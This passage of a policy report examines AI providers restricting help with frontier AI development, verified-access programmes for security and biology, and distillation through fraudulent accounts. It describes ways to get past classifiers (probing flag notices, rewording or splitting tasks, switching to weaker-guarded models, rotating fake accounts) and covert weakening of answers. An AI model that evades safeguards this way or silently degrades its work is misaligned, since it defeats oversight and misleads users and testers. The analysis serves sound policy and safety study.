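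These reasons would justify different gates. A gate meant to slow the field should apply to any team that could advance the frontier, including American ones. To keep chip expertise from adversaries, Anthropic would need to know where its users are and whom they work for, but it could help American chip designers freely. A ban on competing products would not cover a university group with nothing to sell, even if the group published a much better training method. A classifier that sees only the request can't distinguish between these users.

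Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes the restricted category as help with "the development of competing AI models". This wording is closest to the contract-based reason and does not distinguish between careful and careless competitors.

### The outcry and the reversal

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and against distillation, and promised to tell users whenever one of these safeguards passed a request to Claude Opus 4.8. The limits on help with AI development appeared only in the system card, a 319-page safety document, where researchers noticed them within hours.

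*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly published models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

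Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. The company revised the system card on 11 June. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic and a notice shows which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a code for its category. Developers can then resend the request to a weaker model or turn on automatic fallback.

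A flagged user who falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 still gets a good deal of help. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. The gap was wider on the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, another coding test, where Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The user therefore loses relatively little on routine work but much more on difficult problems, where a frontier developer probably most wants help.

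The visible version operated only briefly before the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline on 12 June. It had little effect until the model returned on 1 July.

The reversal satisfied only some of the critics. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert praised the speed of the change but said it did not fully repair trust.

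### Why a hidden screen can be narrower

In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic gave a practical reason for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

Visible notices let an evader see whether each request was flagged. In principle, twenty such yes-or-no results are enough to pick out one wording from about a million. Real searches are messier, but an evader can rename functions, remove telling words or split up the task until the notice stops appearing. To keep up, the provider has to flag a wider range of requests than it means to target, and that range will include requests from honest users.

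If the screen is hidden, an evader has to infer whether a request was flagged from the quality of the answer. Suppose Fable's training scripts fail 20% of the time at full strength and 30% of the time when the safeguard weakens them. An evader would need to run about 300 scripts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that difference. An evader who had never seen Fable's full-strength work on such tasks would also have nothing to compare the answers with.

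Honest users also cannot tell when an answer has been weakened. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that users can work around a mistaken refusal they can see, but nobody can detect a mistaken silent one. If 3% of all requests concern machine learning, and the affected 0.03% of traffic falls entirely within that group, one machine-learning request in a hundred gets a weakened answer. A researcher who wanted to be sure of avoiding it would have to check all hundred answers.

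A visible screen that flagged ten times as many requests would send ten of a researcher's hundred requests to Opus 4.8. The researcher would know which ten, and could trust that Anthropic had not weakened the other ninety. For many people that is better, despite the extra flags.

Secrecy also rules out appeals, so the provider has to find its own mistakes by sampling flagged requests and guessing what the users were doing. The visible version lets users appeal but makes more errors, and Anthropic warned at the time of the reversal that users might see more false positives.

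### Safety researchers and outside testers

Some safety researchers, including interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata, hesitated to use Fable 5 under the original policy because they couldn't tell whether it would affect them. Their uncertainty was reasonable because, as mkotlikov observes, a pretraining pipeline is largely code for loading and dividing data, and a classifier can't reliably determine from that code how large the model will be.

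David Manheim, another researcher, reported that Fable had blocked queries about alignment. This is evidence that the safeguards can obstruct safety research, but individual reports can't show how often they do.

Anthropic responded to such worries by saying that the restrictions do not affect "the vast majority of coding and ML work". This can be true of machine learning as a whole but not of a particular group. Most machine-learning researchers never work on a pretraining pipeline, but someone who wants to filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data has to. The reply is stronger against Neyshabur's objection, since building a model that finds tumours in scans doesn't normally require frontier language-model development.

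The hidden version could also have misled people testing the model. A university group measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had weakened the answers. The system card discusses the risk that a misaligned Claude could undermine research at other AI developers. An outsider looking for that kind of sabotage would have had to distinguish it from Anthropic's deliberate weakening of the answers.

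In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". That stretches the usual meaning of the term, because the model would have been doing what its developer intended, but the result for the person relying on it would be much the same as if it were misaligned. Visible fallback largely removes the testing problem, since a tester can see which model answered and exclude the fallback model's answers.

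### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic's own researchers could still use the unrestricted model. Ball thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour. Interconnects described it as an attempt to entrench Anthropic's lead, and asked why the company used a visible classifier for biology but not for AI research if both were about safety. The change to a visible fallback resolved that inconsistency, but Anthropic kept its advantage.

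The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz earlier argued, in Anthropic's defence, that a company may legitimately refuse to help its competitors. The advantage at stake may be considerable. According to his *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR estimates that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by up to three times. The larger the speedup, the more Anthropic gains commercially from keeping its best model to itself, but also the more dangerous it would be to share the model with a careless rival. The estimate therefore can't show whether commercial advantage or safety mattered more to Anthropic.

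Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction. He wrote that the laboratory with the top model "must agree THEY must not use it for working on frontier AI", while everyone else should have access. This would avoid the hardest part of gating, because a company knows who its employees are and what it has assigned them to do. It would also answer the objection that the restriction concentrates power, since it would help those who are behind.

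Howard added that by definition the frontier would then not advance, but that doesn't follow. The leader could still make progress with its researchers and its older models. A rival could also overtake the leader by combining the leader's model with its own work. As the new leader, it would then have to stop using its own best model. This might happen several times, and the frontier would advance each time.

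The proposal would still slow the field somewhat. In the simple model earlier in this report, the gate on outside users slowed frontier research by 2.7%. Suppose the provider does 30% of frontier research and giving up its best model cuts its own speed-up from 1.5 to 1.4. The field would then slow by 2%, and no customer would be wrongly refused. If the provider restricted both its customers and itself, the slowdown would be about 4.7%. These figures leave out the extra help rivals would get from a model better than their own, which could offset part of the slowdown.

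Anthropic has a reason other than profit to resist Howard's rule, which could let a less careful company take a more careful one's place at the frontier and the influence that comes with it.

### Effects on the model itself

The system card also discusses whether the hidden safeguard might have harmed the model. Anthropic looks for signs of distress in its models in case they are capable of wellbeing. Section 7.6 describes two concerns that arose from developing what Anthropic calls "our competitive use safeguards".

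Early prototypes of the safeguard interfered with the model's capabilities while it was running. They caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by apparent distress, in Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5. Anthropic compares the behaviour to "answer thrashing", in which a model keeps switching between answers. It then measured distress through outward signs and probes, which detect related patterns in the model's activations. The version it launched showed no more apparent distress than the model without the safeguard.

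Anthropic also tried to find out whether the safeguard went against the model's preferences by giving Claude models internal documents about the plans and interviewing them, partly by automated means. Mythos 5 raised various concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. The model preferred the later design, which passes requests to a weaker model, but still had some concerns. Anthropic says it is working to reduce these to a level Mythos 5 finds acceptable.

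The interviews are weak evidence of anything the model might experience. According to the same card, Mythos 5's outputs repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The probes provide some of that evidence, though nobody knows how closely the patterns they detect correspond to feelings.

The prototypes matter to users regardless of the welfare question. Trying to make one kind of answer less useful made the model reason badly, which is closer to the critics' idea of sabotage than giving less detail would be. Visible fallback avoids this problem because Opus 4.8 answers at its normal strength.

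### The safeguard in later models

The restriction remained after the dispute, and in late November 2026 Anthropic's guide still listed it as a reason for refusal, under the code "frontier_llm". The guide covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as well as recent models in the cheaper Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and subject, so these models may not all restrict AI development equally. Anthropic also warns in the guide that benign machine-learning work can trigger a refusal in this category.

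Anthropic normally doesn't charge developers for a request that it blocks before the model produces any output, but it now charges for blocked requests involving AI development, biology, or attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, so it partly addresses the problem of probing.

The price of probing is too low to stop a serious evader. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), a 5,000-token probe costs five cents, and a thousand probes would cost $50. The thousand flags those probes would leave on one account would probably be a better defence, if someone at Anthropic looked at them.

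Anthropic justifies charging in these categories by saying that, as of September 2026, it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them. Its guide doesn't give the share of flags that were correct, and when targets are rare, even a low volume of false positives can make up most of the flags.

Anthropic has been more specific about other subjects. It reported the 85% cut in biology fallbacks in August, and it says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. The guide has no comparable figure for AI development.

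A wrong flag can also affect later requests. When a developer turns on automatic fallback, the system sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the weaker model, usually for about an hour. This saves the developer from paying for repeated refusals. But a safety researcher whose first question about a training script triggers the classifier may lose Fable for the rest of the debugging session, even for questions that would have passed on their own.

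It is less clear how the restriction applies to Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but not for AI development. This omission is weak evidence that the company has dropped the restriction, because the announcement of Fable 5 also left it out.

Anthropic has announced no exemption process for AI research, including safety research. By contrast, for Fable 5.1 it described a verification programme for the life sciences and a planned one for cybersecurity. It had expanded both by the launch of Fable 5.2, and organisations that pass can apply for the less restricted Mythos model. An alignment group that needs help with a large training job can reword its request or accept the weaker model, but it can't submit its project for review to keep Fable's full help.

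### A fourteen-day wait for Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. As in Howard's proposal, the developer gives up some use of its own best model, but only for two weeks and without promising outsiders more access.

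The wait is gating by purpose in the full sense, since it separates capabilities research from the company's other uses of the same model. Anthropic is well placed to make that separation because it hires the researchers, assigns their projects and already divides its computing power between safety and capability work.

Some projects would still be hard to classify, such as a reward model that makes answers both more honest and more useful. If Anthropic applied its existing accounting rule, work that served both aims equally would count as capabilities research and have to wait. Delaying such work by mistake would do little harm, because the safety benefit would come only two weeks late. If the public gate misclassifies a customer, however, the restriction has no end date.

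The wait probably has little effect on speed. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came out about eleven weeks apart on average, so if each counted as a new frontier model, the wait would apply around 18% of the time. If the older model makes researchers 1.8 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one 1.9 times, each wait would set the company back by less than a day, slowing it by about 1% between releases.

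The wait may be more valuable as time for testing. A company that immediately uses a new model to build its successor could pass on a hidden flaw before anyone notices it. Two weeks would give safety researchers some time to look for sabotage or careless mistakes while capabilities teams kept using the older model.

How much the wait narrows Anthropic's advantage over its customers depends on when the wait starts. Interconnects estimated that Fable 5's underlying model finished training more than two months before the public could use it. If a 14-day wait had started at the end of training, Anthropic's capabilities researchers would have had the model for more than six weeks before the public did.

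Outsiders also can't easily check whether the company keeps to the wait. A team under pressure to improve the next model has an obvious reason to describe its work as safety research, as a customer does. An auditor with access to the company's usage records could compare what staff asked the new model during those two weeks with their assigned projects. This would be much less work than auditing the public's use, and it could show how often people who know all the details of a project still disagree about its purpose.

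## Verified access for security and biology researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax safeguards for vetted security specialists and biologists, but Anthropic has no exemption process for alignment researchers. A provider that wanted to exempt safety researchers from a gate on AI research would probably start by copying one of these programmes.

### Proposals from 2025

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends "differential access" to AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. Attackers and defenders want much the same skills from a model, so developers would shape access to benefit defenders most. They would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Even for the most dangerous capabilities, they would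 give some defenders priority, because attackers may later get similar capabilities elsewhere.

The argument is weaker for AI research. In security, a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it before an attacker exploits it. A safety researcher who gets help first may learn how to make a model more honest, but a rival can still train a larger model and ignore the result.

Wybitul's proposal, which matches users' credentials to restricted categories of output, includes a way to build the control into the model. Gradient routing is a training method that controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. A developer could use it to concentrate knowledge of a subject such as advanced virology in one small module. The system would then require the matching credential whenever the model used that module to answer. This would make the detector part of the model instead of a separate,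 weaker classifier. Wybitul presents this as a theoretical approach. It would probably work less well for restricting help with pretraining code, since a model uses much of the same knowledge to write ordinary software.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested the simpler step of having someone review a user's statement of intended use before the user gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for similar statements, along with proof of identity and promises about security.

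### OpenAI's levels for security work

OpenAI started its security programme in February 2026 because attackers and defenders can make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or a break-in. The company set up a separate invitation-only programme for teams that needed more permissive models. It also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April it added tiers for users willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, as Botcrawl reported.

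By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 asks for a working exploit, the system either flags the request or offers a harmless alternative, such as a program that checks whether a site runs the vulnerable version. The notice on a flagged request suggests rephrasing it or joining the programme. The suggestion to rephrase is as useful to someone trying to evade the safeguard as it is to an honest user.

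At the second level, for vetted defenders, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It won't run the exploit against a live website that the user names, but it offers to help check systems the user owns. Other work allowed at this level includes analyzing malware and taking apart compiled programs to see how they work. Safeguards still block stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

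The third level is a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which does build a workflow for attacking the live target. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. Their access came with stronger verification, a defined scope of approved uses and monitoring for misuse. Since 1 June, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant sign-in. Organisations can instead attest that their own sign-in system is phishing-resistant.

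OpenAI trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available to vetted users, mainly to refuse fewer requests. The company did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

Requests are easier to review in security than in AI research. Breaking into a system is usually legitimate if its owner has agreed to it, so a reviewer can rely largely on written permission instead of judging the researcher's purpose. AI research has no comparable owner who could give a capabilities team or a safety team permission to advance the frontier.

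### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic had a single level of access for security work until October 2026, when it introduced three. The table is based on Anthropic's current guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team is a group that attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
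| Work unlocked | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Proof of professional standing or an established security programme | Authority to test such systems, and the tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
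| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a passport or other photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Those applying for Red Team Access must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

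Much of the evidence for the middle tier comes from assessments others have already made. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A company's internal red team can show a security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

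Anthropic's target time for deciding on applications has changed with demand and with the design of the programme. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* gave a target of two business days in July, when there was only one tier. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave seven business days for all applications. The target for low-risk applicants is now two days again, while high demand is delaying reviews for red teams. Applicants for a higher tier get the lower one while they wait if they qualify for it, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The guide does not give the number of applications, approvals or refusals, so it is hard to tell how selective the review is.

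Anthropic says it may refuse an organisation if its main business is not defensive work or if Anthropic cannot confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities, or whether a government could compel the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For the top tier, it reviews each organisation together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first gave selected defenders its restricted models, moved into that tier without new approval for current models.

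Elisity, a security company in the programme, reports that its access covers only the uses it declared. In a September email to an applicant, Anthropic said that activities such as ransomware development stay blocked regardless of a user's status, and that users can submit suspected false positives for review. Participants need separate approval for each service in which they use the model on behalf of clients.

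Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models the default period is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That may be long enough to notice an attack in progress, but if a provider deletes requests after a month, its long-term record of a researcher will contain little beyond past flags.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes

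OpenAI's first programme for biologists was open to selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* directs these institutions to request an application from their account representative. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse.

A newer route uses a public form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe a research purpose that is "consistent with the applicant’s institutional mission". A hospital that wants to study vaccine responses would easily meet the last requirement, but a property company with the same request would have to explain how the research fits its mission. This tests whether the purpose is plausible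 for the applicant, which is much easier to check than whether it is true.

Under the contract, customers may use the programme only for the activities described in their approved application, and a false or outdated answer is a breach. They attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. If they suspect misuse, they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. They also agree to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over uses that broke the terms. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time, or end access without a refund. Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, apply separately.

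When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said its planned biology programme would enrol a small number of researchers and remove the model's biology and chemistry safeguards for them, while leaving the cybersecurity ones in place. By 27 August it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists*. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Approval for security work doesn't carry over, so a specialist in both fields has to qualify separately for each.

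### The August revision of the biology classifier

In the same month, Anthropic reduced the number of people who needed an exemption. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it no longer thought blocking a narrow list of weapons-related subjects was enough. In one of its tests, for example, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which matters for delivering gene therapies. They outperformed specialised protein models without specific training for the task, and similar skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

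The classifier relies on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and restrict. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks then fell by 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

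Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the old classifier blocking a wide margin of requests that were very probably harmless, and the new one blocking a thinner one. If the diagram is accurate, the change added little risk. The company says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It did not publish the share of such requests that either version misses, or the results of attempts to bypass the new one.

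The 85% drop doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more dual-use requests than the old one. Suppose the old classifier sent 10,000 requests to the weaker model, of which 200 were truly dual-use, and the new one sends 1,500. The drop is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 200 dual-use requests or only 150. If they include only 150, Fable 5 would have given full help with restricted biology on the other 50. Anthropic could show whether the new classifier misses more by running both on the same set of dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and publishing the two miss rates.

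Outside checks would help too. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which concerns a later model, points out that Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version to assess for other dangers but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. This is only indirect evidence about the August classifier.

A provider could apply the same method to AI research. Detailed rules might allow coursework, small interpretability experiments and medical image models without identity checks. Safety researchers who need help with large training jobs would still need an exemption, as professional biologists do.

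### The advantage of large institutions

Like banks' checks on customers, this vetting favours organisations that already have a compliance department. A large drug company can name someone to oversee insider risk and can afford to cover OpenAI's legal losses. A two-person biotechnology firm may have to give that job to one of its founders. An independent penetration tester can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access.

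The companies respond that they have built routes for smaller applicants and will widen access as verification improves. Individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, can join Anthropic's lowest tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. OpenAI gives selected open-source maintainers credits and conditional access to a security tool.

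This answer is reasonable for everyday defence, where a lone researcher can hope for a decision within two days, but less convincing for offensive testing and biology. The companies can reply that a stolen account with permissive access is dangerous whoever owns it, and that a small firm with weak security is easier to steal from. That justifies some of the demands, but not copying all of them for AI research. Someone who stole a safety researcher's account would get better help with training code, which is much less immediately dangerous than a working exploit for a power grid.

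### A tier for AI safety researchers

Anthropic already reviews some proposals from safety researchers through its External Researcher Access Program, which gives free use of its standard models to people working on AI safety and alignment topics the company considers important. Approving the wrong proposal mostly wastes credits. A tier that lifted the limits on frontier model development would need more evidence, and few people in AI could supply it.

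NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes institutional biosafety committees as one of three foundational pillars of oversight for biomedical research, alongside the committees for human subjects and for animals. None of these committees is responsible for deciding whether a training script serves AI safety. Security has professional certificates, but a certificate in AI safety would be less useful, because much of the knowledge it tested would also help a capabilities researcher.

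Suppose a provider nevertheless offered full help with training infrastructure to approved safety projects, and three applicants came forward.

The first is a university group that wants to train a series of small models to study how deception develops. The professor leading it could verify the group and add its students, as Anthropic already allows for its discounted science subscriptions. The group would submit a project description, a letter from its funder and the size of its largest planned training run. The provider would help with runs up to that size, and the university's computing centre could confirm that the group had stayed within the limit. If the project grew, the group would apply again. The group might still publish a training trick that developers found useful, but the provider could accept that risk at this scale.

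The second applicant, an independent researcher, has the same idea but no employer. A passport and a selfie would confirm the researcher's identity but nothing about the project. The provider could adapt Anthropic's route for small testing firms and ask for public code or papers and two references from established safety researchers. It could then limit its help to training that fits on one machine. A frontier developer could pay someone to pose as such a researcher, but it would gain little from help with experiments that small. These rules would mainly disadvantage newcomers who know nobody able to recommend them and independent researchers who need larger models for their work.

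The third applicant is a safety team at a competing AI company that wants to remove dangerous biology from the training data of the company's next leading model. The team would have the least trouble with the paperwork, because the company is easy to identify, controls its devices and can run background checks on its staff. The project is also valuable, because success would make a widely used model safer.

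The limit on size made the other two applications manageable, but it would defeat the purpose of this one, because the filter has to work in a full-sized pretraining pipeline. Any improvement the provider's model makes to that pipeline also helps the capabilities team. If the help made training 2% cheaper, it would save the university group $400 on a $20,000 experiment and the competitor $4 million on a $200 million run. The competitor therefore has a much stronger reason to describe ordinary pipeline work as filtering.

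The provider could restrict access to a few named people, as Anthropic does for its red teams, but this would not control who uses the output, since colleagues can copy code once it is inside the company. Anthropic's rule for security firms would work better. When a firm uses the model to serve clients, the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The competitor's safety team could likewise use the model to build the filter and share only the filter and the list of documents to remove. Its pretraining colleagues would have to fit the filter into the pipeline without the provider's help. That would take them longer, but the arrangement would keep most of the safety benefit.

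Even so, the provider would be judging a rival. To check the team's description of its project, the provider's reviewers might need details of an unreleased model, which the competitor would be foolish to share. The reviewers would also have a commercial reason to refuse access. Anthropic may already face a mild form of this conflict in biology, where it vets drug researchers while running its own laboratory and drug programme (Reuters, *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026). An independent reviewer whom both companies trusted could read the confidential details and report only a decision. That reviewer would still need a rule for projects that make a model both safer and cheaper to train.

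## Evasion, substitutes and agreement among providers

A rival company that applies openly for verified access at least identifies itself to the provider. Several Chinese developers have instead used American models through accounts that hid their identity, according to the US government and the companies that own the models. Most of this use was distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, but it is still the best available evidence of how a well-funded developer would respond if providers restricted access by purpose.

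### Who got past the existing limits

In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) puts the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

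Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three developers had made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba alone had used 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges (Ingham, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI*). The table gives the totals from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for the full three months.

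| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

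Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so these developers were not allowed to use it for any purpose. They still gained access, even though enforcing that rule requires only knowing who the customer is, which is easier than judging what the customer wants. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

OpenAI has had a similar problem, and a memo it sent to Congress in February, reported by the Taipei Times (2026), suggests that its blocks had not ended it. By the summer it was banning thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of linked accounts a week, according to a Chinese technology outlet's account of OpenAI's own report (新智元, *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*, 2026). A House committee also found that Chinese firms kept their access after American companies tightened their controls, ASIS International reports.

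Nearly all of these figures come from the accusers. OpenAI linked part of a campaign that began in July to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. The government advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

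China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment in June. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the distillers.

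The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate, but its reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which matter more for a gate. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described the conduct as a breach of the American companies' terms of service. A provider can close the accounts but would struggle to enforce the contract against a foreign developer that signed up under another name.

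### Research help is harder to detect than copying

Some of the same developers also used Claude for the kind of work that a gate would restrict. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build internal infrastructure for developing models, to create reinforcement learning environments and to study model architecture. Zhipu used it to score and filter training data, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

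This use would be harder to find than distillation because it needs far fewer requests. If a developer had 100 engineers who each sent Claude 200 requests a day, their 20,000 daily requests would be less than 1% of Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million. Their accounts would also look much like those of any busy software company. A provider that searched for huge volumes or repetitive prompts would probably miss these accounts.

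A provider can also make distillation less rewarding, without giving honest users worse answers, by hiding the reasoning a model does before it answers. Developers who copy a model want this reasoning, but most customers can manage without seeing it. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But someone who asks for help with a training script wants the script itself, so the provider can't withhold the valuable part and still answer.

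The US agencies suggest another defence, which is to "subtly alter responses" when a provider suspects distillation. This resembles the hidden weakening of answers that Anthropic abandoned in June, and it would have the same drawback for any honest researcher the provider wrongly suspected.

Zhipu's behaviour shows that a safeguard can protect one model but may matter little when users can switch to another. The company tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on its restricted Mythos models. Vetting customers may have kept distillers out, but distillers also had less reason to try while the same underlying model was on public sale as Fable.

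A developer with thousands of accounts can treat each ban as a business expense. According to 新智元, OpenAI aims to make distillers get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. A gate directed at large developers could realistically have the same aim. The added cost would have to be large compared with what the help is worth to them, which was $4 million for a single training run in the earlier example of a pipeline 2% cheaper to run.

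### What happens to small users

Small users have no spare accounts, so an enforcement campaign can hurt them more than its targets. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that on 8 November many people complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Many of the accounts had been shared or resold, but others belonged to verified students, and some people said they had used only the free version to read papers. OpenAI had not commented, so nobody outside the company could tell how many closures were mistakes. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after eleven days.

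A small user can also turn to another model. In a single anecdotal case, a vaccine researcher in Nigeria wanted to respond to a government call for Lassa fever vaccines. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to help choose parts of the virus for a vaccine to target. ChatGPT and Claude withheld some information. DeepSeek gave much more help, and the researcher now has designs ready for laboratory work.

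The story concerns biology, and it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's help was any good. But the researcher got round two refusals with very little effort and no deception. A capabilities researcher at a small start-up could do the same, and so could a safety researcher whom a gate had turned away by mistake. Both would lose whatever advantage the model they wanted had over the one they ended up using.

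### How good the substitutes are

As of late 2026, the best downloadable models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American ones, though the exact lag is uncertain. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the evidence for the commonly cited lag is open to challenge. It also reports that the gap has narrowed sharply and that some downloadable models are approaching the frontier on cybersecurity benchmarks, but that closed models remain better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit flaws.

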